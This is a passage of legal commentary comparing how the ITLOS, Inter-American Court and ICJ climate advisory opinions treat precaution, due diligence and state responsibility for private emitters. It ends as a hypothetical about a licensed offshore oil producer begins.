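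Another reply is that the Commission had not asked the Tribunal to judge anyone's conduct. As EJIL: Talk!'s *"Stringent Due Diligence", Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* notes, the Tribunal confined itself to primary obligations and did not consider the consequences of breaching them. Courts usually work out what an open standard requires by applying it to particular facts. The European Court of Human Rights had done this six weeks before the opinion, in a case against Switzerland, when it assessed the country's climate policy as a whole and did not treat each shortcoming as a breach in itself. Some scholars were satisfied with the Tribunal's opinion. Freestone, Schofield and colleagues (2024), in *Request for an Advisory Opinion Submitted by the Commission of Small Island*, called it "ground-breaking and authoritative", although one of them, Payam Akhavan,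 had represented the Commission in the case.

In a climate case, a future court could reduce the vagueness considerably by comparing a government's plans with the Paris temperature goal and with the IPCC's finding that limiting warming to 1.5°C implies net zero carbon dioxide emissions globally around 2050. It could then ask the government to explain any large gap. Paragraph 242 would be much harder to apply to a risk with no agreed goal and no equivalent of the IPCC. A court could establish whether the government had looked into the risk and taken some precautions, but it would have few objective grounds for deciding that those precautions were too weak.

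## May 2025: the Inter-American Court ties precaution to human rights

A year after the law of the sea tribunal, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights arrived at a similar standard of care, starting from human rights law. Chile and Colombia had asked the Court on 9 January 2023 what human rights law requires of states in a climate emergency. Its seven judges adopted Advisory Opinion 32/25, *Emergencia climática y derechos humanos* (2025), on 29 May 2025 and published it on 3 July, twenty days before the ICJ delivered its own opinion. The Court's press release, *After the Most Participative Process in Its History* (2025), describes hearings in Barbados and Brazil with more than 180 delegations. Only nine of the 613 participants who sent written observations were states.

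### Which states the opinion addresses

Any member of the Organization of American States (OAS) may ask the Court to interpret the American Convention on Human Rights, or another treaty that protects human rights in the Americas, under Article 64 of the Convention. The judges condensed the two governments' 20 questions into three. These covered substantive rights such as life and health, procedural rights such as access to information, and vulnerable groups. The judges answered by interpreting the Convention and its additional protocol on economic and social rights.

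Those treaties bind only the states that have ratified them. In its official English summary, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights nevertheless maintains that all OAS members should consider the whole opinion, because the provisions are closely related to instruments that bind the entire organisation, particularly the OAS Charter. This wording is modest, and it matters most for the United States and Canada, which belong to the OAS but have not ratified the Convention.

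### From the right to life to environmental risk

Article 1 of the Convention obliges states to respect and guarantee the rights in the Convention. A state respects the right to life by not killing people unlawfully. To guarantee that right, the state must also stop private persons from violating it (paragraph 226). The state fulfils this duty if it takes measures against a "real and immediate" risk that it knows or should know about and has a reasonable chance of preventing.

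The Court applied this reasoning to the environment in Advisory Opinion OC-23/17 of November 2017, which Colombia had requested. The opinion concerned the rights to life and to personal integrity, meaning freedom from physical and mental harm. Environmental damage can kill people or make them ill, so a state that must guarantee those rights must also prevent such damage. The Court required states to exercise diligence in proportion to the risk, and to take effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental harm even without scientific certainty. It had found the precautionary approach in the legislation and high-court decisions of several OAS members, as well as in international instruments. It did not need to show that precaution was a customary rule, because it was interpreting a treaty.

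The Court applied the duty in a later judgment, *La Oroya v. Peru* (2023), holding Peru responsible for failing to regulate a private metal smelter whose emissions had severely harmed local residents. According to Verfassungsblog's *Enhanced Due Diligence* (2025), by the lawyer Rodrigo da Costa Sales, Peru had for years neither published data on environmental health nor acted on evidence of severe pollution. Under the Convention, a state owes the duty to its own population too, whereas in the Trail Smelter arbitration the injury counted because the fumes crossed a border.

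### Precaution in paragraphs 228 and 229

In its 2025 opinion, the Court treated precaution as a complement to prevention. It repeated its 2017 rule and based it on the duty of due diligence and the *pro persona* principle, under which judges prefer the interpretation that best protects the individual. It also extended the rule from environmental harm to the human rights violations that result from such harm. A state must act once it knows, or should know, that its own agents or private parties may create a risk of serious and irreversible damage, inside or outside its territory, even without absolute certainty (229).

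This threshold is lower than the "plausible indications" that the Seabed Disputes Chamber required in 2011, because the Inter-American Court mentioned only a possibility. Some evidence is probably still necessary, since a government can hardly be expected to know of a danger that nobody has given reasons to suspect. The duty is also stricter, because paragraph 229 requires a state to adopt necessary and effective measures, whereas under the 2011 opinion a state breached its duty if it disregarded the risk. The Court's formula omits the Rio Declaration's reference to cost-effective measures, although the Court considers cost a few paragraphs later.

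The paragraph is less exact about the harm. The Court first wrote of "serious or irreversible" damage, the wording of the Rio Declaration, and a few lines later of damage that is "serious and irreversible". Under the second version, the rule would not cover serious harm that can be repaired. The change looks accidental, and the judges did not explain it.

Like ITLOS, the Court hardly needed precaution to establish the danger. It relied mainly on IPCC reports and found in paragraph 234 that the risks of climate change and the scale and irreversibility of the damage are largely foreseeable.

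Precaution had a more definite effect on climate adaptation measures. According to the official summary, if an adaptation plan might harm an ecosystem, the state must assess its environmental impact and confirm that the plan is viable before developing or authorising it. A government planning a sea wall across a mangrove coast would have to complete the assessment before approving the work, however urgent the flooding.

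### Enhanced due diligence

The duty to guarantee rights is an obligation of conduct (231), and the Court adopted ITLOS's factors for judging how much diligence is due (232). It required "enhanced due diligence" of states because of the information on the climate emergency that is available or that states have a duty to produce, the extreme gravity of the effects, and the urgency of preventing irreparable harm to people (233). Because states must produce information as well as collect it, a government cannot lower the standard by choosing not to investigate.

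Paragraph 236 sets out nine elements of the standard. States must assess the risks exhaustively and take ambitious preventive measures to avoid the worst climate scenarios. They must use the best available science, build human rights into every climate policy, and keep monitoring the effects of their actions. They must also comply strictly with procedural rights, be transparent and accountable, regulate and supervise corporate due diligence, and strengthen international cooperation, especially on technology, finance and expertise.

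Most of this list describes how a government should reach and review its decisions. Briard, in *IACtHR, Advisory Opinion 32/25, 29 May 2025*, notes that the Court based the standard on the ITLOS opinion and avoided prescriptive formulas. Still, a list of procedures is easier to apply than the word "stringent" alone. A judge can check whether a state has carried out a risk assessment, or whether anyone monitors the results, without first deciding how much the law requires the state to cut emissions.

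The Court also explained how to recognise the best available science, whereas ITLOS had mainly described the IPCC. The criteria in the official summary include up-to-date knowledge, rigorous peer review, reproducible results, and clear communication of uncertainties and assumptions. In a field that has no equivalent of the IPCC, they would help a government reject a poor study but not decide what to do when two good studies conflict.

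### What states must require of companies

The Court has jurisdiction over states, not companies. It therefore expressed its demands as duties to legislate, supervise and punish (345 to 357), some of which are quite detailed:

- States must enact laws that oblige companies to exercise due diligence on human rights and climate change along their entire value chain. The process should suit the company's size and sector, cover suppliers at home and abroad, and lead to remedies where the company has caused harm.
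- Companies must disclose the greenhouse gas emissions of their value chains in an accessible form and take steps to reduce emissions.
- States must ensure independent evaluation of companies' due diligence and public access to the relevant information.
- Heavy emitters must face stricter obligations, which may include higher taxes or special operating conditions. The law should also make it possible to hold a parent company responsible for the emissions of its subsidiaries.
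- States must discourage greenwashing and undue corporate influence over politics and regulators.
- States must review their trade and investment agreements so that these do not restrict climate action.

The Court said every state must, at a minimum, strictly monitor cement manufacture, agro-industry, and the exploration, extraction, transport and processing of fossil fuels, along with the inputs these sectors use (353). Supervisory bodies must be independent and have enough staff, money and technical capacity. The available penalties must include an order to stop unlawful activities and compensation for damage to the climate system (356).

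Passos Gomes (2025) considers the emphasis on concrete measures that apply to business activities one of the opinion's novelties. The legal basis for these measures is uneven. The general duty to prevent abuses by companies comes from the Court's earlier judgments. For the specific demands on disclosure, value chains and greenwashing, the judges cited similar recommendations in a non-binding 2023 information note by a UN working group on business and human rights.

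### Where the Court went further than the Tribunal

ITLOS held states to stringent due diligence over private emitters but left them to choose the measures. The Inter-American Court also let each state design its own strategy but prescribed much more of the content. ITLOS had declined to treat 1.5°C of warming as a legal limit. ELAW's *Emergencia climática y derechos humanos, Opinión consultiva AO 32/25* (2026) explains that the Inter-American Court made that threshold the minimum starting point for national targets, which states must put into binding law with deadlines.

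The Inter-American Court also interpreted a treaty that protects people, whereas the duties before ITLOS concern the marine environment. Under Article 44 of the American Convention, any person or group may bring a complaint against a state party to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The Court held that people abroad who suffer climate damage fall within the jurisdiction of the state where it originated, if there is a causal link between the damage and that state (296). Proving that link for a single country's emissions would be difficult.

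The Court also reached three conclusions that the ITLOS opinion does not contain. It recognised a human right to a healthy climate, accepted that nature holds rights, and declared that the prohibition of massive and irreversible environmental damage is *jus cogens*, a rule from which no treaty may depart.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that this is regional law. According to the reference site doc.surf, only around 20 of the 35 states in the Americas have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and a government in Europe or Asia has no duty to follow its reading of the Convention. Supporters can reply that other treaties, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protect the same right to life, and that judges elsewhere read the Court's decisions. Da Costa Sales cites a Kenyan court that drew on *La Oroya* when it ordered the restoration of land and water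 damaged by pipeline construction. This makes the opinion a useful precedent, but the Convention still does not bind states that never joined it.

A second objection is that the judges made law. The Court's president, Nancy Hernández López, dissented on the rights of nature and on *jus cogens*. In *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernández López* (2025), she pointed out that the Convention defines a person as a human being. She argued that giving rights to rivers or ecosystems therefore exceeds what the states consented to and requires an amendment or a new treaty. The majority answered that recognising nature's rights is compatible with the Convention's general obligations and with a growing trend in national law. It prevailed on the rights of nature by four votes to three, according to the human rights organisation CEJIL (2025).

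The dissent is persuasive on nature, but it weakens the case for the duty of care much less. The news site Noticias del 6 reports that the judges agreed unanimously on the obligation to guarantee rights, including the standard of enhanced due diligence. That obligation is in the Convention's text, and the Court has applied it to private violence since a 1988 judgment against Honduras.

In Verfassungsblog's *Climate Change and the Environment at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (2026), Hernández López defended the opinion as a whole against the charge of overreach, arguing that the Court determined what the law requires and left the choice of policies to democratic deliberation. The long list of demands on companies makes that distinction somewhat harder to maintain. She also wrote there that scientific uncertainty "activates" precaution and shifts the burden of proof to those whose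 actions risk irreversible harm. The Court made no such shift in paragraphs 226 to 237, where it explained precaution and due diligence, and in Pulp Mills the ICJ had refused to infer one from precaution.

The third objection concerns poorer states. A critique published by the news agency Pressenza supports the opinion's aims but calls its effective implementation "highly questionable", partly because of structural inequalities between states. The nine elements require scientists, inspectors and courts that a small Caribbean island may not have. The Court replied in part in paragraph 237, which applies the duty of prevention to developed and developing states alike. The extent and cost of the measures depend on each state's circumstances and on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which states that have contributed more to the problem must do more. Wealthier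 states must also cooperate on finance and technology. This reply is weaker in practice because the two richest countries in the OAS are not parties to the Convention.

### The right to life outside the environment

The Convention protects life whatever the source of the danger. The Court cited its judgments on two massacres in Colombia, at Mapiripán and Pueblo Bello, to support the duty to prevent harm by private parties. It cited a 2020 judgment against Brazil about workers at a fireworks factory to support the duty to regulate, supervise and inspect dangerous private activities. Neither duty depends on pollution, so the right to life also appeals to lawyers who argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI.

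Precaution does not obviously extend as far. The Court took it from environmental instruments and introduced it as a rule for environmental matters, and the damage mentioned in paragraph 229 is environmental damage and its consequences for people. Outside that field, the opinion's test is still the real and immediate risk of paragraph 226. Under that test, a government that learns of unstable explosives in a warehouse beside a school must act. Its duty is much less clear if a laboratory plans to modify a virus and specialists disagree about whether the result could infect humans. One could argue that the Court's two grounds for precaution, due diligence and the *pro persona* principle, apply to every right in the Convention. The judges had no reason to decide this, because Chile and Colombia had asked only about the climate.

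The word "immediate" may not rule out harm that develops slowly. The Court cited *La Oroya* for the same test, and the harm in that case built up over years of exposure to toxic emissions. But Peru had evidence of severe pollution, so the case does not establish that a disputed risk would count as "real".

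## July 2025: the International Court of Justice on risk, science and precaution

The ICJ was the last of the three courts to deliver its opinion, on 23 July 2025, and had the widest questions to answer. The General Assembly had asked what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, for other states and for present and future generations. It had also asked what the legal consequences are for states that cause significant harm. In the text that the United Nations circulated, the judges read the first question as covering all of international law (paragraph 98) and every act or omission that leads to emissions, including the production and use of fossil fuels (paragraph 94).

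According to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025, Obligations of States*, the climate opinion was only the fifth of the Court's 29 advisory opinions to be unanimous, although judges attached twelve separate opinions to it.

Some governments had argued that the climate treaties were the only relevant law because they were careful compromises that more general rules should not disturb. The Court found no sign that the parties had meant the treaties to displace customary law (168 to 171), so it applied both the treaties and the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, points out that custom still binds the United States after it leaves the Paris Agreement.

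### From risk to a stringent standard

The duty of prevention arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, before any harm occurs (274). The international lawyer Jutta Brunnée, writing in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), considers this a crucial clarification. Earlier judgments, including Pulp Mills, had seemed to imply that a state which neglected preventive steps breached the duty only if damage followed. The ICJ has now made clear that the neglect itself can be wrongful. Otherwise precaution would have little practical value, since a state could ignore an uncertain danger and escape responsibility whenever no harm resulted.

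To decide whether an activity creates such a risk, the Court adopted the ITLOS test, which combines the probability or foreseeability of harm with its severity or magnitude (275). States must also consider the possible long-term effects of current activities. The more probable and the more serious the possible harm, the more demanding the standard of conduct. Like ITLOS, the Court did not explain what to do if a harm is very serious but improbable. It called for an assessment of the risk and level of harm "combined", which suggests that great severity can partly make up for low probability.

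Greenhouse gases posed a different difficulty because no single emitter causes climate change. The Court held that many small contributions can together create a risk of significant harm, even if nobody can work out each state's share (276). Based on the IPCC reports, it found that accumulated emissions are already causing such harm (278). The judges had met past and present IPCC authors before the hearings, and Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks this probably made them more confident about the science.

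Courts normally decide case by case what due diligence requires, because it depends on each state's circumstances. In paragraph 137, the ICJ added that it can sometimes identify a general standard from the overall character of a risk. It considered this especially appropriate for the climate because the risk's character was "indisputably established" and the danger was urgent and affected every state. It then held that the standard is stringent and calls for heightened vigilance (paragraph 138).

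Scientific agreement therefore helped the Court to set a standard for all states without first examining any government's conduct, and it justified setting that standard high. If experts disputed the nature of a risk, a court following this reasoning would probably go back to judging each state on its own facts.

### Precaution as a guiding principle

The Court divided the applicable law into rules that bind states directly and principles that guide the interpretation and application of those rules. It placed the "precautionary approach or principle" among the guiding principles, together with sustainable development, equity, intergenerational equity, and common but differentiated responsibilities (161). It explained precaution only briefly, noting that many participants had raised the question, quoting Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, and observing that under the UN Framework Convention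 on Climate Change precautionary measures should also be taken under the related climate treaties (158).

The Court explained the role of some of the other principles more fully. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities creates no new obligations but helps to interpret treaties and determine customary rules (151). Intergenerational equity operates within the limits of existing law (157). If precaution works in the same way, a claimant who shows that a government was incautious would also have to identify a binding duty, such as the duty of prevention, and use precaution to argue that this duty required more than the government did.

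The judges left out the "polluter pays" principle, under which the polluter should in principle bear the cost of pollution (160). Like precaution, it appears in the Rio Declaration, but it is not in the climate treaties, and it was not accepted as applying directly between states unless a treaty provides for it. Inclusion in the Rio Declaration was therefore not enough, but precaution was also supported by the Framework Convention, which has 198 parties. The Court discussed precaution again when it explained what due diligence involves, so the relevance of precaution does not seem limited to climate change.

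### Three levels of evidence

In paragraphs 283, 293 and 294, the Court linked what a state must do to the strength of the scientific evidence. Together these passages form a scale, though the Court did not present them as one.

The lowest level is "plausible indications" of a potential risk. A state that disregards them fails to exercise due diligence (294). At a minimum, officials must examine such indications and decide how to respond.

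If there is reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm, the state must take appropriate measures to prevent it (293), so investigation alone would no longer be enough. These measures include legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, with enough vigilance to make the system work (281).

The standard becomes more demanding for all states if generally recognised scientific evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable (283). The Court placed climate change at this level by citing its earlier finding that the standard is stringent.

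Suppose a dam stands on a river that flows into a neighbouring country. One engineer reports seepage that might weaken the wall, and another thinks it harmless. This is probably a plausible indication of risk, so the government must look into it. Instruments later show reliably that the wall has a one in 200 chance each year of failing and flooding a wetland across the border. The government now has reliable evidence of a risk, so it must order repairs or lower the water, even though the wall is unlikely to fail in any given year. If engineers generally agree that the wall will probably collapse in the spring, the most demanding standard applies.

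The one in 200 chance matters because evidence of a risk can be reliable even when the harm is unlikely. A well-measured small probability can satisfy paragraph 293. It would not meet the description "highly probable" in paragraph 283, but a state could still face a demanding standard if the consequences were grave enough, because paragraph 275 also takes severity into account. The Court began the sentence about highly probable harm with "thus", which suggests that it was applying the general rule in paragraph 275 rather than limiting it.

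Judge Charlesworth wrote in a separate opinion that prevention focuses on "risk" and precaution on "uncertainty", and that the two lie on a continuum (quoted in Lalonde, 2026, *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*). A known one in 200 chance that a dam will fail is a risk in this sense, whereas not knowing whether seepage threatens the dam is uncertainty.

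The Court's wording is less firm when the evidence is stronger than plausible indications but not yet reliable. States "are required" to act on reliable evidence, but in the next sentence the Court wrote that they "should" not refrain from or delay preventive action because of scientific uncertainty (293). A government could argue that "should" expresses only a recommendation. That argument might excuse a government that studied the problem for several years before regulating, but it cannot excuse complete inaction, since ignoring plausible indications breaches the duty under paragraph 294.

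The Rio rule also requires a threat of more serious harm than the duty of prevention does. That duty covers significant harm, but the Court repeated the Rio Declaration's condition that there be a threat of serious or irreversible damage (293). The Court did not define "plausible", "reliable" or "generally recognised". In a climate case the IPCC's reports largely remove the need for definitions, but in other fields the parties would dispute each word.

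### What paragraph 294 adopts from the 2011 opinion

Paragraph 294 is the ICJ's main statement on precaution. In it, the Court agreed with the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion, which treated precaution as an integral part of due diligence for states that sponsor seabed mining. The ICJ applied this to the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm, which every state owes, settling what had been only a plausible inference since 2011. It also went considerably further than its single sentence about precaution in Pulp Mills.

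The Court quoted the Chamber's words about plausible indications and its conclusion that a state may not disregard the risks, but left out its words about the duty to take all appropriate measures. The Court mentioned appropriate measures in the preceding paragraph, in connection with reliable evidence. It also wrote that precaution is part of due diligence "in that sense", which seems to refer to the ban on disregarding risks.

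A government could therefore argue that it owes a merely plausible risk no more than serious attention. Its opponents would reply that the ICJ agreed with the Chamber's conclusion and cited the whole paragraph. They could add that, in paragraph 136, the Court listed "if necessary, precautionary measures" among the things due diligence requires, which implies action as well as study. The opponents' reading fits the opinion as a whole better, but it leaves open how strong the measures must be.

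For precaution, the ICJ relied on a 2011 text rather than the stronger paragraph 242 of ITLOS's 2024 climate opinion, which also treated inadequate attention to a risk as a breach. The court cited the paragraphs immediately before and after, 241 and 243, to support the stringent standard, but did not explain why it passed over 242. The 2011 text requires a minimum level of evidence, which may have made it easier for fifteen judges to accept. Brunnée attributes the quoted words to the 2024 opinion, a small error that hides the difference between the two texts.

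The last sentence of paragraph 294 adds another qualification, which is that precaution guides states "where applicable" in determining the standard of conduct that the duty of prevention requires. The phrase may mean that precaution applies only where the Rio conditions of a threat of serious or irreversible damage and incomplete science are met. It could also mean that some activities or areas of law fall outside the principle. The first meaning is more likely because the Court had just restated those conditions, but a state that wanted to resist precaution in a new field would rely on the second.

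In these paragraphs the Court did not return to the burden of proof, the point on which Argentina's argument had failed in Pulp Mills. Elsewhere it held that if a state is outside the climate treaties and does not co-operate with their parties, it has the full burden of showing that its policies comply with customary law (315). Foster wonders whether this signals a reversal of the usual burden. If it does, the burden shifts because the state failed to co-operate, not because the harm is uncertain.

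### Research, risky technologies and impact assessment

Due diligence requires a state to "actively pursue" the scientific information it needs to assess the probability and seriousness of harm (283), so it cannot limit its obligations by remaining ignorant. If research turns a plausible indication into reliable evidence, the state must take appropriate measures. New knowledge can also make the standard more demanding over time (284), including for activities that began under older rules (313).

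The duty depends on a state's capability. A state that lacks the resources to obtain scientific information or to act on it properly may not be at fault if it fails to take preventive measures (283). A state with strong universities and well-funded regulators can hardly use this excuse. The Court did not specify how much research is enough, or whether the activity may continue during the research.

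The Court did address technologies that may themselves be dangerous. States should use readily available technology to reduce a risk, but must use it with "prudence and caution" if it creates further risks (286). ITLOS had used the same words in the 1999 tuna case. States should also share information to reduce the chance that a climate measure will harm another country (285). Foster reads these paragraphs as a warning against acting alone and suggests they could apply to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth or storing carbon in the ocean.

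Lalonde criticises the Court for saying nothing about precaution in relation to carbon dioxide removal, although most net-zero plans depend on it. Planting forests on the necessary scale, for instance, has led to land grabs from Indigenous and rural communities. The criticism is partly right. Paragraph 286 contains a general rule for risky climate technologies, but the judges did not apply it to any of them or explain how to weigh a technology's dangers against those of the warming it might prevent.

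Paragraph 286 is also limited to the means of preventing or mitigating environmental harm, so it does not cover all new technologies. A government that wanted to regulate a risky product with no environmental purpose would have to rely on the general duty of prevention instead.

Risk assessment is a separate, procedural part of due diligence (295). The Court treated the duty to assess environmental impact, recognised in Pulp Mills, as one expression of a more general rule that states must assess risks to the environment (297). Because emissions come from so many sources, a state may reasonably assess them through general procedures that cover whole classes of activity. It must still require individual assessments for particularly significant projects, based on the best available science (298).

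Those assessments may have to include "downstream effects", such as the emissions from burning oil after a company has extracted it. As Foster reports, Judges Bhandari and Cleveland wrote in a joint declaration that governments must consider this combustion when they license or subsidise production. Foster finds the reference to general procedures less clear, since it might cover a national decision to reopen bidding for oil exploration or a much broader review of many kinds of activity.

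A state cannot decide for itself, with final effect, whether its efforts are sufficient. Whether a significant risk exists, and how due diligence applies to it, must be determined objectively (300). A government's sincere belief that a danger is imaginary is no defence if the evidence shows otherwise. When the evidence is disputed, someone must still decide which experts are more convincing, and the Court did not indicate how a judge should do this.

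### The two courts compared

ITLOS and the ICJ agreed that due diligence includes precaution and that greenhouse gases require a stringent standard. They differed on the points below.

| Point | ITLOS, May 2024 | ICJ, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of the duty | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which binds its parties | Customary duty of prevention, which binds all states, alongside treaties |
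| Place of precaution | Implicit in the definition of marine pollution (213) and part of due diligence (242) | Guiding principle (161) and part of due diligence (294) |
| Evidence needed | No minimum restated; the duty applies even if evidence is insufficient (242) | Plausible indications of potential risks (294) |
| What breaches the duty | Disregarding a risk or not adequately accounting for it (242) | Disregarding a risk (294) |
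| Effect on impact assessment | May narrow a state's discretion (361) | No express link (295 to 298) |
| Customary status | Quotes the 2011 remark about a trend towards custom (213) | No such remark in the passages on precaution |

The ITLOS version is stricter than the ICJ version but binds fewer states. Neither court held that every state must adequately account for every environmental risk. The Tribunal was interpreting a single convention, and the ICJ did not adopt the Tribunal's stronger wording. Lawyers may combine the two opinions to argue for such a rule, as a view of how the law should develop. They would have some support, since the ICJ held that treaties can help to determine the content of custom (312) and cited the Tribunal's opinion repeatedly.

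Charlesworth preferred the Tribunal's explanation of how precaution affects the duty to carry out impact assessments, which, according to Lalonde, she called a "valuable model". Under the ITLOS opinion, a claimant can argue that uncertainty is itself a reason to order a study. The ICJ discussed precaution and assessment in adjacent passages but did not connect them, so a claimant relying on its opinion would have to make that connection.

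### Whether precaution is now a customary rule

The ICJ did not declare precaution to be a rule of customary law. It discussed the duties of prevention and co-operation under the heading "Customary international law" and precaution under "Other principles". The Court concluded from state practice and many international instruments that the customary character of the duty to co-operate had been established (140). It did not examine whether the same was true of precaution.

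The Court endorsed the Chamber's view that precaution works through due diligence. A state that disregards a plausible risk of environmental harm therefore breaches the customary duty of prevention, whatever the legal status of precaution itself.

Later commentators have focused more on this function than on the label. For Brunnée, writing in Völkerrechtsblog, the significant development is the Court's agreement that precaution is integral to due diligence. Foster lists precaution as one of seven elements that determine what due diligence requires, and elsewhere praises the "thoroughness and care" with which the Court handled it. In a passage that Lalonde quotes, however, Charlesworth objected that the Court had not explained how precaution applies to climate change or how it fits with states' other obligations.

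Charlesworth's criticism is more convincing on the content of precaution. The Court devoted three short paragraphs to precaution, and two of them largely restate the Rio Declaration. Foster is right that the judges connected precaution with both treaties and customary law, but a government would learn little from those paragraphs about when to move from investigating a risk to regulating it.

Precaution's legal status still matters in one situation, when a danger falls outside the duty to prevent environmental harm. If precaution were an independent customary rule of general scope, a claimant could rely on it directly. Under the ICJ's approach, the claimant must first find another binding duty to which precaution can attach.

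### Whether precaution affected the result

The argument that precaution was unnecessary to the Court's reasoning is the same as for the ITLOS opinion. The Court derived the stringent standard in paragraphs 137 and 138 from the fact that the risk was established, so the standard would stand without the remarks on precaution in paragraphs 293 and 294. On this view, those remarks are an aside, and a later court could give them little weight.

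However, the General Assembly had asked the ICJ to say what states' obligations are, not to decide a dispute. The Court answered partly by listing the elements of due diligence, including precaution, so its remarks about precaution are part of the answer even though the standard for emissions would be the same without them. The judges also wrote in general terms, referring to the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, not only to the climate, and expecting the elements to provide guidance "for different situations" (300).

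A commentator on Columbia Law School's blog observes that the opinion sets out principles in broad, abstract terms and applies them only to a limited extent. Such wording is easy to apply to another environmental danger, but it gives judges no example to follow like the catch limits in the 1999 tuna order. The opinion is therefore good authority that precaution is part of due diligence, but weak authority for any particular precautionary measure.

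Lalonde fears that the vagueness will also harm climate policy, because states may claim that they have only a loose duty of precaution about potential harms, not a firm duty to prevent highly probable ones. Paragraph 137 rules out that argument for climate change as a whole. The argument could still succeed for a particular local effect, because the Court left whether a specific harm or risk results from climate change to be decided case by case (paragraph 278).

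The Court could have applied precaution more broadly without doubting the climate science. The IPCC assigns probabilities to its emission pathways, and some of its 1.5°C pathways have only a somewhat better than even chance of meeting that limit. A government could follow one of them and still face a large risk of missing the goal. Precaution might require a safer pathway, with earlier emission cuts or less reliance on removing carbon dioxide later. Foster and Lalonde both note that the Court did not compare the pathways, so it never reached this question.

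Precaution might also affect responsibility for past emissions. The Court recognised that when obligations arose could depend on when there was sufficient scientific understanding of climate change, but left the matter for cases against particular states (97). A precautionary standard would put that date earlier, since plausible indications usually come before scientific agreement. A claimant would still have to prove that the duty of prevention included precaution when the emissions occurred, because a state is responsible only for breaching obligations then in force. The ICJ's main judicial authority for including precaution in that duty dates from 2011, more than twenty years after the IPCC's first report.

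## How the opinions make states answerable for private emitters

The private sector produces most greenhouse gas emissions. *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, by the Cambridge law professor Harro van Asselt, cites a database that traces 70% of global carbon dioxide emissions since the start of the Industrial Revolution to 180 private and state-owned companies. But the opinions concern the obligations of states, and some participants told the ICJ that international law does not treat a private company's emissions as the conduct of its government. Whether the opinions can extend to another private industry depends on how the Court answered that argument.

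### The state's own omission

A state is responsible in international law only if an act or omission breaches one of its obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's own. The acts of ministers, regulators and other state organs are always attributable to the state (paragraph 427). A private oil company is not a state organ, so its conduct is normally not attributable to the state.

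In paragraph 428 of its advisory opinion, as circulated by the United Nations, the ICJ noted that due diligence requires states to regulate private actors. A state that fails to do so is responsible for its own omission, so the question of attributing the private actors' conduct to the state "does not arise". The Court gave the example of a state that fails to take the legislative and regulatory measures necessary to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction.

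To hold a state responsible for a company's emissions, a claimant must show what the government should have done and did not do. Adding up the emissions is not enough, so a state with good laws and conscientious inspectors may avoid responsibility even for a heavy polluter.

Occasionally a company's conduct does count as the state's own. Van Asselt points out that the Seabed Disputes Chamber mentioned two such situations in 2011, one where the state has empowered the company to act as its organ and one where the state acknowledges and adopts the company's conduct. The ICJ did not discuss either. These situations could matter for state-owned oil producers, although state ownership alone is not normally enough to attribute a company's conduct to the state.

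### From the Tehran embassy to the climate opinions

The Court cited two of its earlier judgments for the standard in paragraph 428. The older one, from 1980, concerned the US embassy in Tehran, which militants stormed on 4 November 1979. The Court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, because the militants were not then acting on the state's behalf. It still held Iran responsible, because the authorities had a treaty obligation to protect the embassy and took no appropriate steps to prevent the attack or stop it (paragraph 63 of that judgment). The Court treated the militants' conduct as Iran's own only from the point when Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation.

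The reasoning in paragraph 428 is not limited to environmental law, since the embassy case did not involve pollution. But a claimant who relies on it must first identify an existing duty that covers the harm in question. In the embassy case, Iran breached specific duties to protect diplomats and their premises, and the Court did not suggest that a government must prevent every harmful act by a private person.

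The other judgment was Pulp Mills, in which the ICJ explained what supervising a private business involves. Paragraph 197 requires a state to adopt appropriate rules. The state must also be vigilant in enforcing them and exercise administrative control over "public and private operators", for instance by monitoring their activities.

ITLOS developed the same idea in its climate opinion. It required states to have a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and to exercise enough vigilance to make that system work (para. 235). It considered due diligence particularly relevant where private persons or entities carry out most of the activities in question, and called greenhouse gas emissions "a primary example" (para. 236). The Tribunal also took a broad view of which companies a state must supervise. Activities under a state's jurisdiction or control include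 those in its exclusive economic zone and may include those on ships and aircraft registered in that state (para. 247).

The ICJ then applied this reasoning beyond the law of the sea. It read the General Assembly's question as covering the conduct of non-state actors within a state's jurisdiction or effective control (95). Under the Paris Agreement, states must exercise due diligence over private activities when they take measures to meet their national climate targets (252). Under the customary duty of prevention, the Court counted private acts towards cumulative harm (276) and required states to regulate private operators as well as public ones (282). The Court also listed regulating private actors among the measures that human rights law may require (403).

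The customary duty is the most important of these for other industries, because it is not confined to the climate.

### What regulation must contain

Taken together, the two opinions and Pulp Mills require a state to have:

- legislation that binds both public and private operators. For the climate, the rules must aim at the "deep, rapid, and sustained" cuts in emissions that are necessary to prevent significant harm (ICJ, 282).
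- administrative procedures through which officials can control what operators do. A permit system is an obvious example.
- enforcement, which according to ITLOS may include inspection, administrative guidance, investigation, prosecution and court proceedings (284).
- monitoring, so that officials discover whether companies are complying.

The law of the sea convention also requires states to ensure that victims of marine pollution can obtain prompt and adequate compensation, or other relief, from persons under the state's jurisdiction. This lets victims claim against the company itself in a national court.

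Because the duty is one of conduct, ITLOS considered it unreasonable to hold a diligent state responsible "simply because such pollution has occurred" (236). The ICJ agreed, but held that a state is responsible if it fails to take all measures within its power to prevent significant harm (409).

The Court probably did not mean "all measures within its power" literally, since in the same paragraph it made due diligence the test and required an assessment of each state's circumstances. On a literal reading, hardly any state would comply, because almost any government could have closed one more power station. In its discussion of the Paris Agreement, the Court asked for measures "reasonably capable" of achieving the national target (253). That standard is easier to apply, because a judge can ask whether the measures could plausibly meet the target.

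### A licensed and subsidised oil producer

Suppose a wealthy coastal state licenses a private company to open an offshore oil field and exempts the company from a tax that other businesses pay. The company will export most of the oil. The state's climate law sets no limits on oil and gas production, and the ministry approves the field without assessing the emissions from burning the oil.

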